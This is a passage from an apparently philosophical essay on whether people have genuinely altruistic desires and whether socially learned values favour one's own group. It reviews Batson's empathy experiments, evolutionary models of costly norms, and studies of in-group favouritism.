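Both sides in the debate about altruism would ordinarily say that Emma wants something for its own sake if she doesn't believe it will bring her anything else. A critic could insist that a desire which began as a means always remains one, but Stich replies that neither side has used the words this way.

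A computer model shows how a motive might outlast the rewards that instilled it. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a learner who could move a boulder out of another player's way. A simulated caregiver rewarded the learner whenever the other player reached a goal. Once the caregiver left, a learner that depended on these rewards soon stopped helping. But a learner that had built its own model of what the caregiver rewarded, and used it to reward itself, went on helping in situations it had never met. The first learner roughly fits Slote's theory, and the second roughly fits Emma. An egoist can still object that Emma is also acting for a reward, which is now her own clear conscience.

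### Does a selfish source taint a desire?

In *The Ways of Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz classify desires by what they aim at and by the mechanism that produced them. They call a desire egoistically produced if it comes from a mechanism that evolved only because it increased its owner's reproductive success. Their main example of such a mechanism is learning from reward, which is so ancient that even sea slugs have it. A desire is altruistically produced if it comes from a mechanism that evolved at least partly because it increased the reproductive success of others. An inborn urge to soothe a crying baby might be one. Combining the two classifications gives the following scheme.

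| What the desire aims at | Mechanism evolved at least partly for others' benefit | Mechanism evolved only for its owner's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Another's good | Classical altruism | Nonclassical altruism |
| Neither | Impersonal agency | Impersonal agency |
| One's own good | Egoism | Egoism |

A reward-trained desire to help is nonclassical altruism if the person now wants the other's good for its own sake. Piccinini and Schulz give the example of soldiers who learn to care about their comrades through shared rewards and punishments and the bonds that result. A soldier may want the same things for his comrades as for his brothers, although the two desires have different sources. The scheme also covers people who help without aiming at anyone's good, such as a man who enlists for the adventure and ends up protecting his town.

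According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scheme also counts a desire to help as altruistic when someone forms it purely as a means to their own good. A child who shares only for praise would then be a kind of altruist. This description conflicts with the definition in *The Ways of Altruism*, which covers only ultimate desires.

A selfish source shouldn't make a desire to help others egoistic, though some people will feel that nonclassical altruism is second-rate because the helper has the desire only as a result of having benefited from it. The "egoism" in its source is a fact about evolution. A sea slug learns from reward without any plan for its own good, and the mechanism it shares with us doesn't involve such a plan either. We also don't judge other desires by their source. Suppose a father uses praise to teach his daughter to eat well and save money, purely for her sake.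 As an adult, she wants to be healthy and financially secure. Her father's unselfish love doesn't make these desires altruistic, because they are still desires for her own good.

A motive's source does affect what training can achieve. Piccinini and Schulz point out that rewarding a desire can only strengthen it once it has occurred, so the first desire to help must come from something other than reward. Parents who want to teach concern for others therefore need an existing tendency to build on, such as toddlers' readiness to pick up what an adult has dropped. With that starting point, Piccinini and Schulz think, people can learn to *want* to help. They add that people who run campaigns against bullying seldom consider training bullies to stop wanting to bully.

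They admit that their evolutionary argument is inconclusive. It gives reasons to expect that rewards can produce ultimate desires for another's good, but it doesn't show whether people have such desires. Daniel Batson ran experiments to find out.

### Helping Janet in secret

Batson began with empathy, meaning feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone who is suffering. He distinguished it from personal distress, which is being upset or alarmed oneself. Many studies had found that people who feel empathy are more likely to help. Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that they help because empathy gives them an ultimate desire for the other person's good. To test it, he and his colleagues took one egoistic explanation at a time and looked for a situation in which a selfish person would behave differently from an altruist.

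One egoistic explanation of helping is that people fear what others will think if they refuse, especially when the victim arouses sympathy. Fultz and colleagues, including Batson, tested this in *Social Evaluation and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1986). Female students read notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from out of state who was lonely and wanted a friend. The researchers told some to imagine how Janet felt and others to stay objective and concentrate on how she got her message across. The students then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her.

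For half of the students, the choice was secret. They believed that nobody else would read the notes, they replied in a sealed envelope, and they knew that Janet wouldn't hear if they refused. The others understood that both Janet and the experimenter would know their choice.

Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more help whether or not others would know their choice. On a scale from 0 (no meeting) to 4 (more than ten hours), they averaged 2.44 when the choice was secret, compared with 1.29 for students who had stayed objective. When others would know, the averages were 1.71 and 0.67. If fear of disapproval had caused the effect of empathy, the effect should have disappeared when the choice was secret.

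The experiment was small, and a recent attempt to repeat it had mixed results. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) registered their plans in advance and tested 280 undergraduates, this time including men. Neither the instructions nor the secrecy made a significant difference to how much help people offered. Students who *reported* more empathy did offer more help, but this is weaker evidence, because warm-hearted people might feel more empathy and help more without one causing the other. The researchers called the replication partially successful, though they had been more negative in an earlier draft of the paper, where they wrote that the results "sit uneasily" with those of 1986.

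The new results don't give egoism much support either. If students had volunteered mainly to avoid looking bad, more of them should have volunteered when others would know their choice.

*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) combined experiments in which people were told either to stay objective or to imagine another person's feelings, and compared each instruction with no instructions at all. The first instruction reduced empathy, but the second did not significantly increase it. So the "high-empathy" students in these experiments may have been reacting as they normally would, while the others held their feelings back.

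### Walking away from Elaine

Another egoistic explanation is that people find it unpleasant to watch someone suffer, and they help in order to stop feeling that way. If so, they should be just as happy to leave when leaving is easy. Batson and four colleagues tested this in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). In the first experiment, 44 female students watched a recording of an actor, which they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, getting electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

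Some observers were free to go if they refused. Others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each observer a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, which showed values and interests either very like the observer's own or very different. These are the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
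| Elaine was different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most observers who felt little empathy left when they could, as the egoist would expect. Those who felt more empathy helped whether or not they could leave. Batson's group found the same pattern in several experiments with other victims and other means of escape.

They also found that when they told observers the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even people who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. This is consistent with altruism, since a person can care about Elaine and care more about avoiding pain. But it suggests the altruistic desire in these experiments was not very strong.

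An egoist can also object that leaving the room may not stop the unpleasantness. People who feel for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her after they leave, which would give them a selfish reason to help even when they are free to go. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easily people thought they could stop thinking about the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected this to be fairly easy.

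Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection in *Reinterpreting the Empathy–Altruism Relationship* (1997), arguing that people help those with whom they feel a kind of oneness, and that empathy itself doesn't lead them to help. They measured oneness by asking people to choose among pairs of overlapping circles and to say how readily they would use the word "we". Batson's group criticized their methods and ran two new experiments in which empathy did seem to increase helping. In any case, feeling close to someone isn't the same as believing that you are that person. Nobody who chose a pair of overlapping circles thought they would feel Elaine's shocks, whereas a woman of thirty who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the one who spends the money.

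Most of the early experiments on empathy and helping were small, but McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) tested the basic connection in a preregistered study with 680 online participants and described their findings as "unambiguously supportive". The study is good evidence that empathy goes with helping, but it didn't test why.

The experiments also don't show where the helpers' desires came from. Stich notes that all of Batson's participants were American and nearly all were college students. He suggests that even if they were altruists, altruism might be common in some cultures and rare in others, like a taste for very spicy food. That possibility should appeal to anyone who thinks society can teach people to care.

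### A punishment nobody can hide from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe in a supernatural being who knows what they do and think, and who may reward or punish them for it in this life or the next. Suppose some of Batson's students believed that God wanted them to help the needy and would be especially displeased if they ignored someone they pitied. They would have had a selfish reason to help Janet even when sealed envelopes hid their choice from her and the experimenter, and to help Elaine even when they were free to leave.

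Batson claimed to have ruled out every known egoistic explanation, but his experiments hadn't ruled out fear of God's judgement. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing believers with people who don't expect God to judge them. If empathy made atheists just as willing to help in secret, fear of God could not be the whole explanation.

A defender of egoism can always think of another hidden reward, such as feeling pleased with oneself or avoiding guilt. Batson's group tested several of these explanations, and the results appear to count against each, although some researchers remain unconvinced.

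### Keeping a rule and caring about a person

Even if Batson had eliminated every selfish motive, he would not have shown that people are altruists, because they might have been following norms. Sripada and Stich hold that people follow the rules of their culture as an end in itself. American children learn that they should be kind to a lonely newcomer and shouldn't abandon someone in pain. A student who had internalized these rules would follow them in secret as well as in public, and she wouldn't feel released from them just because she could easily leave. Instructions to imagine Janet's feelings might work by reminding her of the rule. The results would look just like those Batson expected from altruists.

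If this is the right explanation, psychological egoism is still false, since one ultimate desire to keep a rule is enough to refute it. The egoist may answer that the student keeps the rule only to avoid guilt, but people normally feel guilty about breaking a rule because they already care about keeping it. Such a desire doesn't support altruism, though, because it isn't a desire for anybody's good.

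Stich himself sometimes describes this differently. He says that people in a culture whose norms require helping will acquire ultimate desires to help, and that they will be psychological altruists when they act on these desires. He may be right about some people, because training in the same rule could leave one person wanting to follow the rule and another wanting to help.

Suppose a woman's church expects members to take meals to the sick. She arrives with a casserole and finds that a neighbour has already brought dinner and the patient is asleep. If she wanted the patient to have a good meal and some rest, she can go home happy. If she wanted to do what her church expects, she still has a reason to deliver the casserole and may ring the bell. On an ordinary day nobody could tell which she wanted, and she may well want both, but the two desires lead to different behaviour when keeping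 the rule does no good.

Mill's virtuous person seems closer to the woman who rings the bell. Mill wrote that people should love virtue for itself, even in cases where it doesn't produce the benefits that make it a virtue. His reason was practical, since someone who stops each time to ask whether honesty will do any good is less reliable than someone who is simply honest. Teaching people to love virtue this way may be best for everyone's happiness, even though they learn to love virtue itself rather than everyone's happiness.

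Reward is likely to produce attachment to rules unless the teacher is careful about what to reward. In their simulation, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner rewarded the learner when the other player reached the goal. They remark that rewarding the learner for moving the boulder might have been more natural, as a parent would probably do. But then a simple learner would have concluded that the point was to move boulders. Children don't learn what a rule is for from praise for good deeds, but they can usually work it out, especially if somebody explains it.

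In their replication of the Janet experiment, McCauley and colleagues asked students how strongly they endorsed a "principle of care", roughly that people should help those in need. Students who endorsed it more strongly were more willing to volunteer, even in secret, and the researchers took this as evidence of genuine concern for strangers. The finding does count against fear of disapproval as the motive. But a student who believes that people *should* help the needy might volunteer to live up to that principle, so the finding fits a norm-following motive at least as well as an altruistic one.

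Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that people repeat previously rewarded actions out of habit, even when no reward is on offer. Other helpful acts may be responses that natural selection has built in. A man who holds doors open for strangers may have no purpose in mind, selfish or otherwise. Such habits would refute the claim that people always *act* from self-interest, but not the claim that all their ultimate desires are for their own good.

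Piaia Mendonca Junior (2023), in *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires*, argues that defining altruism by ultimate desires makes it virtually impossible to find out whether altruism exists, and proposes treating it as a virtue instead. He is right that an experiment which rules out one hidden motive usually leaves others. But the woman with the casserole shows that ultimate desires can make a visible difference, so the question may still be answerable. Researchers would need to study more situations in which keeping a rule and doing someone good require different actions.

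The difference matters most for the common good where rules don't require people to help outsiders. Someone who only wants to keep the rules has no reason to help them, while someone who cares about people's welfare might. But care can be selective too. The students who were so willing to take Elaine's shocks had read that she shared their values and interests. Among those who read that she didn't and were free to leave, more than four out of five left instead of taking the shocks for her.

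## Do socially learned values favour one's own group over everyone else?

The critics' argument depends on C2, the claim that groups teach loyalty to themselves. Examples of this are easy to find, but so are examples of churches and schools that teach people to care about strangers. Some researchers have therefore built mathematical models to work out which kinds of rules are likely to last. Others have run experiments in which people can help their own group, another group, or both.

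In the models, "altruism" has its biological meaning, which concerns how many children people have, not their motives. The psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon noted in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) that this is far from ordinary usage. Judged by number of children, Don Juan was presumably more successful than Croesus or Caesar. A millionaire who gives away his fortune is an altruist in this sense only if he has fewer children as a result.

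### Simon's tax on docility

Simon wanted to show how altruism could survive natural selection. He started with a population in which a proportion *p* are altruists. Each altruist's behaviour adds *b* children to the population, which go to members at random, and costs the altruist *c* children. If people would otherwise have *X* children each, the averages are:

- altruists: *X* − *c* + *bp*
- selfish people: *X* + *bp*

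Everyone gets the same help, so selfish people always have *c* more children than altruists. Suppose *X* is 2, *b* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and 40 per cent of people are altruists. Altruists then average 2.1 children and selfish people 2.2. If children take after their parents, altruists will make up only 38.9 per cent of the next generation, and their share will keep falling.

Simon's solution was *docility*, or readiness to learn from others. People who learn easily pick up useful skills, and manners and values that make others willing to help them. But they can't test everything they learn. Most people avoid hot stoves without having touched one, and many believe that less cholesterol would be good for them without having read the medical evidence. If they insisted on checking every piece of advice, they would lose much of its benefit. A society can therefore include some rules that help others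 but disadvantage the learner, and docile people will accept these along with the rest. Simon compared this sacrifice to a tax on the benefits of docility. Even when people notice that a rule disadvantages them, guilt and shame tend to make them follow it.

If docility is worth *d* extra children, the averages become:

- docile people: *X* + *d* − *c* + *bp*
- everyone else: *X* + *bp*

Docile people now average *d* − *c* more children than others, so altruism spreads as long as *d* is greater than *c*. If docility adds 0.3 children in the example, docile people average 2.4 children and the others still average 2.2, so the docile share rises from 40 to 42.1 per cent in one generation. If the society's rules become more demanding and *c* rises to 0.4, docile people will have 0.1 fewer children than everyone else and start to die out.

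Simon also calculated how much sacrifice a society should ask of its docile members, assuming that each further sacrifice brings a smaller benefit. Docile people multiply fastest if the society stops raising its demands when one more child given up adds 1/*p* children to the population, where *p* is the share of people who are docile. That threshold is ten children when one person in ten is docile and about one when nearly everyone is, so a society with a larger share of docile people can ask more of each of them.

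This is good news for A3, because it means evolution doesn't rule out people who learn to make real sacrifices for others. But the model doesn't determine what a society will teach. Simon thought a society could just as well teach people to want wealth, power or glory, for example because ambitious leaders would help it exploit resources or defend itself against enemies. In his account, the rules that last are those that make a society grow faster than its rivals. The people who receive the benefit *b* all belong to the altruist's own society, and the equations don't cover anyone else.

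### How costly norms spread with useful ones

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003), the economist Herbert Gintis turned Simon's idea into a model with both genes and culture. A gene lets people internalize norms but slightly lowers their fitness. People with the gene can acquire two norms. The first, such as washing or planning ahead, benefits the person who follows it. The second, such as bravery, benefits the group but lowers the follower's fitness. The figures below assume that the gene lowers fitness by 5 per cent, the first norm raises it by 30 per cent and the second lowers it by 5 per cent.

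| Person | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Can't internalize norms | 1.00 |
| Has internalized only the useful norm | 0.95 × 1.30 = 1.24 |
| Has internalized both norms | 0.95 × 1.30 × 0.95 = 1.17 |
| Has internalized only the costly norm | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 |

People with both norms do better than people who can't internalize any, so the gene can spread even though it exposes people to the costly norm. In Gintis's phrase, the costly norm can "hitchhike" on the useful one.

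However, people with only the useful norm do best of all, so the norm that lowers fitness needs something to keep it from dying out. In the model, people other than parents keep it going by teaching it through schools, rituals, gossip and shunning. In a society where nearly everyone follows the norm, it can last if, among people whose parents didn't pass it on, the fraction who learn it from others is greater than the fraction of fitness it takes away. If the norm lowers fitness by 5 per cent, others therefore need to teach it to only slightly more than 5 per cent of those people.

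Gintis accepted Dennis Wrong's complaint that sociologists exaggerate how passively people absorb norms, so he added to his model a tendency to copy people who are doing better, which works against the costly norm. If *s* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.3, the norm survives unless the rate of copying exceeds (0.3 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.36. A very costly norm would not survive, because people who ignored it would do too well. Gintis thought this might be why no society has lasted long on the principle that people should contribute according to their ability and take according to their needs.

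Groups can sustain behaviour that demands more sacrifice by teaching members to punish shirkers. Suppose cooperating lowers a person's fitness by 10 per cent, which is too much for conscience alone to sustain. If 80 per cent of members are willing to punish and only 5 per cent shirk, each punisher loses 0.05 × 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.6 per cent, even if punishers together lose as much fitness as the shirkers they punish. A norm of punishing can then survive where a norm of cooperating would not, and the threat of punishment makes selfish people cooperate too.

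Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, doubt that people absorb costly norms by mistake, because anyone can see that going to war is dangerous or that a person who doesn't steal will sometimes go without. They think it more plausible that people copy others when choosing between options they know little about. In their simulations, following the majority brought no separate benefit, and people who did so from conviction never averaged more than about a third of the population. Even so, these people raised cooperation substantially by helping to start and prolong spells of it, and their effect was greatest when they were about a tenth of the population.

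Their objection weakens Simon's and Gintis's explanation of heroism more than their explanation of everyday sacrifices. Simon's own examples include voting, which takes so little effort that hardly anyone would bother to resist the norm. Gintis added that people can't easily tell which norms are for their own good. A child who hears that dirt causes disease, for example, may also hear that wickedness does.

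### What Gintis meant by "prosocial"

Under the hitchhiking argument, the norm that people sacrifice to follow need not be a good one. People who can internalize norms can also internalize harmful ones, and Gintis cites accounts of societies whose norms seriously harm their own members, such as dangerous contests of physical prowess. His explanation for why most norms aren't like this is that societies with better norms grow faster than the others.

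He tested this in a simulation of 256 groups that each began with 100 members. Every group had its own version of the costly norm, scored from −1 to 1 for its effect on the group. If everyone in a group followed its norm, each member's fitness changed by that score (a score of −0.5 lowered it by 0.5), apart from the cost of following the norm. In every round about 5 per cent of each group moved to a neighbouring group, and when a group became too small, a copy of another group replaced it. The average score rose from near zero to above 0.9. The share of people who followed such a norm rose from 10 per cent to more than 85 per cent, and no group with a harmful norm survived.

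Gintis concluded that competition between groups favours "prosocial" norms, but "prosocial" here means good for the group that has the norm. Suppose members of one group share water during a drought, and members of another steal it from their neighbours. If both norms benefit their members equally, they score equally in the model, which doesn't include the neighbours' losses. If those losses were included, stealing might score even higher, because weakening rivals gives a group an advantage over them.

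Norms that help outsiders can also spread in such a world if they benefit the group that holds them. A group whose members deal honestly with foreigners may attract more trade. A norm of giving money to distant strangers, like the nurse's, brings the group no such benefit. By Gintis's condition, it could still last inside a group that taught it well, as long as following it took little sacrifice, but competition between groups would work against it.

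### Did altruism evolve together with war?

Groups can also compete by fighting. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Choi and Bowles (2007) asked whether war could explain *parochial altruism*, their term for generosity to one's own group combined with hostility to others. Other writers use the term more loosely, for people who make sacrifices for their own group and are merely indifferent to outsiders. Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group. Participants also punished people from another language group more severely for being ungenerous to a member of the participants' own group.

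Their model contains four types of people:

| | Altruistic | Not altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile to outsiders** | Contributes to the group and fights for it | Provokes conflicts but won't fight |
| **Tolerant of outsiders** | Contributes to the group and deals peacefully with others | Contributes nothing and deals peacefully with others |

The simulations had 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shared, so the altruist got back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Tolerant people gained 0.001 from each tolerant member of another group they met in peace. Hostile people missed these gains. So within any single group, tolerant, selfish people did best.

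War could reverse this. The more hostile people there were on either side, the more likely a meeting between groups was to turn hostile, and a hostile meeting was more likely to become a war if one side had many more fighters. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides died. The losers then suffered further deaths in proportion to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If 60 per cent of the winners and 40 per cent of the losers were fighters, half of the losing group's survivors died, and the winners' children took their places.

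In the simulations, neither altruism nor hostility could spread without the other. Populations spent most of their time in either a peaceful or a warlike state. In the peaceful state, most people were tolerant and selfish, only 4 per cent were parochial altruists, and about a quarter of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. A population could change from peaceful to warlike in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

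A parochial altruist in the model would have had more children by becoming selfish or tolerant. The type survived because groups with many fighters mostly fought groups with few, so the rewards of victory went mainly to other parochial altruists.

The hopeful argument depends on people who are both tolerant and altruistic, and such people were rare in both conditions. Even they fall well short of acting for everyone's good, because they make sacrifices only for their own group and benefit from their peaceful dealings with outsiders. Choi and Bowles expected them to be generous to outsiders as well, but nobody in the model can make sacrifices to help another group, so we can't use it to test whether that generosity would survive.

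Choi and Bowles's model also does not show that people are born warlike. They said there was no evidence that the genes they had imagined exist, and that anyone drawing conclusions about people today would have to include learning, because teaching and experience can redirect or even override hostility to outsiders.

Later writers have been more critical. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, accept that the theory is consistent but say the evidence is mixed for its assumptions about how often and how brutally early humans fought. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, write that most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible. They think a cultural version, in which war changes what people want within a lifetime or a few generations, is still worth testing. The review *Parochial cooperation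 in wild chimpanzees* mentions two alternatives to war as an explanation of human cooperation, the need to raise children together and the need to find food together.

A threat from outside doesn't always make people more generous to their own group. In a field study in Northern Ireland, Silva and Mace measured donations to charity before, during and after an outbreak of violence between the two communities. Rusch and colleagues report that during the violence people gave less to neutral charities, to the other community's charities and to their own community's.

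### Groups that form in a few minutes

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments that tested how little it takes to make people favour their own group. In one of them, teenage boys from Bristol looked at pairs of paintings and said which painting in each pair they preferred. The researchers then told each boy privately that he had preferred the works of Paul Klee or those of Wassily Kandinsky, but they had assigned the boys at random. Each boy divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by a number and a group. He never gave money to himself.

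The boys gave more to their own group, but they also cared about being ahead of the other group. In some choices, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, 13 to each, or 7 to his own and 1 to the other. They leaned towards the last option, though it gave their own group the least.

Nobody had taught these boys to be loyal to admirers of Klee, so their behaviour is hard to reconcile with C2, the claim that people learn loyalty from the groups they belong to. They may have learned a general habit of backing their own side, perhaps from school teams, or they may have been born with a tendency to do so. Either way, if a society stopped teaching loyalty to the nation, people might attach themselves to something else. But people can't be very deeply attached to a group they joined in ten minutes, and the same readiness to join could lead them to attach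 themselves to a wider group.

Real groups overlap more than Tajfel's did. Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, studied how people treat a group that has only some things in common with them. They recruited 376 students from two German universities for online sessions and put them into small teams. Teammates attended the same university and session, preferred the same painter and earned a reward together by identifying paintings. For each student, outsiders shared none of these features with the team, and a middle group shared one or two, such as the university and the painter.

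Each student then gave away 60 coins, one at a time. For each coin, they silently chose one group's cup, rolled a die at home, and followed a rule about whether the coin should go into that cup or another. Nobody else could see the choice or the roll, so students could cheat for their own team without risking their reputation. With three cups, a student who followed the rule would put about 10 of every 30 coins into each.

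When the middle group shared both the university and the painter, teammates got an average of 11.8 coins out of 30, the middle group 9.7 and outsiders 8.5. When it shared only the university, the middle group and outsiders both got about 8.9. Sharing only the painter didn't help the middle group either. Houf and Schwieren suggest that people treat everyone below a certain threshold as outsiders. Students who had all three cups from the beginning treated the middle group much like outsiders for the first 30 coins. For the next 30, after rereading the instructions, they treated it almost exactly as the rule required.

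The evidence for a threshold is weak, because the four kinds of middle group in the experiment didn't differ significantly from one another. The favouritism towards teammates is better established, but it was mild. Students gave their own team fewer than two extra coins in 30, even in complete privacy. If the threshold is real, a teacher who wants pupils to care about outsiders will need to point to more than one thing that pupils and outsiders have in common.

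### How much more do people cooperate with insiders?

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined many experiments in which people could cooperate with members of their own group or of another. They measured the difference using the effect size *d* (unrelated to Simon's *d*), which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Overall, *d* was 0.32, which researchers usually consider small to medium. If we picked at random one person dealing with an insider and another dealing with an outsider, the first would be more cooperative about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no favouritism.

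How strongly people favoured their own group depended on the game. In dictator games, where one person decides how much to give, the effect size (*d*) was only 0.19. It rose to 0.42 in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's result depends on what the other does. Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew which group the other belonged to. So people seem to favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to cooperate in return. An experiment by Dorrough and colleagues, which Rusch and colleagues describe, fits this explanation. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and at first treated insiders and outsiders alike. Over time they came to expect more from insiders, and only then began to favour them.

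Why people favour their own group matters to anyone who wants to widen their concern. A player who cooperates with insiders because he trusts them may have nothing against outsiders, and better information about how outsiders behave might be enough to change what he does, whereas a player who cares less about outsiders would need a change of values.

Critics such as Niebuhr are most concerned about nations. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano and colleagues had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country, partners from other countries and partners whose nationality they didn't know. People cooperated more with their compatriots, to a similar degree across the nations. It made little difference whether their decisions were public or private, or how culturally distant the foreign partner was. According to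 *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (2023), the preference for compatriots was significant in 39 of the 42 countries. Neither the quality of government, the burden of disease nor the spread of world religions predicted where it would be stronger.

This uniformity contrasts with the very different levels of generosity that Henrich and colleagues found across fifteen small-scale societies. How much people give seems to vary more between societies than how much they favour their compatriots. One explanation is that national favouritism has little to do with teaching. Another is that every modern state teaches it, with flags, anthems and history lessons. If so, comparing states could not reveal the effect of that teaching, which is the same problem the Danish language posed for twin studies.

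### Helping insiders without harming outsiders

In many conflicts nobody can help their own side without hurting the other. A soldier defends his comrades by shooting at enemy soldiers, so we can't tell from his conduct whether he wanted to protect his friends or to kill his enemies.

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation*, designed a game that separates these two motives. Each player in two groups of three receives some money and can keep it or put it into either of two pools. The first pool benefits the player's own group and has no effect on the other group. The second benefits the player's own group by the same amount but also takes money from the other group. Choosing the second pool over the first therefore gains the player's group only a bigger lead.

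Players put only about 6 per cent of their money into the harmful pool, which helped their own group at the other group's expense. In an older version of the game, where that pool was the only way to help one's group, players put in about 30 per cent. When group members could talk before playing, they contributed more to the harmless pool, which helped their group without hurting the other, but not to the harmful one. Most of what looked like aggression in the older game was a willingness to help one's own group at others' expense when there was no other way to help it.

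The groups in this experiment had no history that would give players a reason to dislike each other. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, therefore repeated it with 395 fans of four German football clubs, including the bitter rivals Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. Each fan decided what to do with €40, though the researchers paid out only six participants, chosen at random. This time 23 per cent of fans chose to harm the other group, while 56 per cent chose to help their own without harming anyone. Fans who faced their club's rival were no more likely to choose harm than fans who faced supporters of their own club.

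Weisel and Böhm also tried a new version in which the second pool helped the other group instead of harming it. Helping both groups cost players no more than helping only their own, and their own group got the same amount either way. Overall, 53 per cent of fans helped both groups and 35 per cent helped only their own. But when the other group supported their club's great rival, 60 per cent of fans withheld the free help.

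A second study, with 1,550 students who supported German political parties, had similar results for ordinary rivalries. The exception was the National Democratic Party, a far-right party whose supporters the other students regarded as morally wrong, not just as opponents. Among students who contributed anything, about half chose to harm this party's supporters when they could, and 85 per cent withheld free help from them.

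People can be hostile to another group without provocation. Cacault and colleagues, whose work Rusch and colleagues summarize, found that players sometimes took money from a defenceless group when they could have helped their own side just as well without doing so. Some of this hostility may be preventable. In another study in the same collection, Weisel found that people who had first had a chance to help another group were reluctant to harm it afterwards.

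The most worrying result for the common good is how many people withheld help they could have given without losing anything themselves. Someone who never harms foreigners but always passes them over when giving help is not acting for the welfare of everyone affected. People may be slow to notice this failing in themselves, because withholding help usually seems less bad than doing harm.

### How many people treat insiders and outsiders alike?

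Experiments that compare generosity to insiders with generosity to outsiders have trouble with selfish people. Someone who keeps everything gives both groups the same amount, namely nothing, and so looks impartial. Böhm and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring two preferences separately. They describe a person's preferences with the formula

*u* = *x* + *αx*ᵢ + *γx*ₒ

Here *x* is the person's own gain, *x*ᵢ is the gain of a member of their group and *x*ₒ is the gain of an outsider. *α* is the weight the person gives to an insider's gain relative to their own, and *γ* is the weight they give to an outsider's. A universalist gives both the same weight, so *γ* equals *α*. Someone whose *γ* is lower than their *α* favours insiders, but is hostile to outsiders only if *γ* is below zero, which means they count an outsider's loss as a gain.

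To measure concern for insiders, the researchers had people make six choices about how to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. To measure impartiality, they had them make six similar choices between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves. They collected 2,156 such pairs of measurements in five studies, mostly from German students, German football fans and Americans online:

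| | Impartial between groups | Mildly favoured insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Generous to an insider at their own expense | 43% | 14% |
| Mostly looked after themselves | 8% | 29% |

The remaining 6 per cent included people who strongly favoured insiders and people who favoured outsiders. The largest group was both generous and impartial, which is the result the hopeful side would want.

We shouldn't conclude that 43 per cent of people care about everyone, because the studies compared groups such as engineering and business students, men and women, or Democrats and Republicans, and a person could be impartial between these while caring little about foreigners. The participants also gave up nothing by being impartial. Among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia that has deadly conflicts with its neighbours, researchers asked 111 people about a hostile group, and all but 11 mildly favoured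 their own group.

Unexpectedly, people who were more generous to insiders tended to be *less* biased against outsiders, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62 in every study except the one of the Nyangatom in Ethiopia, which found no relationship. Corr and colleagues (2015), in *An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'*, had already found no connection between how altruistic people were and how strongly they favoured their own group. These results count against the idea that generosity to insiders and bias against outsiders come from the same disposition, because then the most generous people should also be the most biased.

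Some people are both generous to their own group and biased against outsiders, and they can be dangerous. When Böhm and colleagues had 193 football fans play the game in which players can help their own group only by harming the other, fans with both traits contributed the most. The study of the Nyangatom partly supported the idea that war produces such people. Those who lived near hostile neighbours were more generous to their own people than those who lived several days' walk away (*d* = 0.40), but no more biased. In a further study, 236 Americans were slightly more biased between groups they saw as being in serious conflict than between groups they saw as getting along (*d* = 0.14), but their generosity to insiders was the same. Choi and Bowles's model cannot produce this difference in bias, because each person in it is either hostile to all other groups or tolerant of all of them.

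Surveys can reach more people than experiments, but they usually involve imaginary money. Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, in *Moral Universalism* (2022), asked a representative sample of Americans to divide hypothetical sums between a stranger and a member of one of their own groups. Those who divided the money more equally reported giving less to local causes and more to global ones. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, in *Universalism* (2025), put similar questions to about 64,000 people in 60 countries and found large differences both between countries and within them. Romano and colleagues, by contrast, had found that national favouritism was much the same everywhere. The surveys asked about several kinds of groups, not only nations, and respondents could claim to be impartial without giving up any real money.

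This evidence supports a weaker form of C2. People tend to favour their own groups, but the average preference is modest, and many people show little or none in a given experiment. The same person may also favour one of their groups strongly and another hardly at all. Most people who favour their own group aren't hostile to outsiders.

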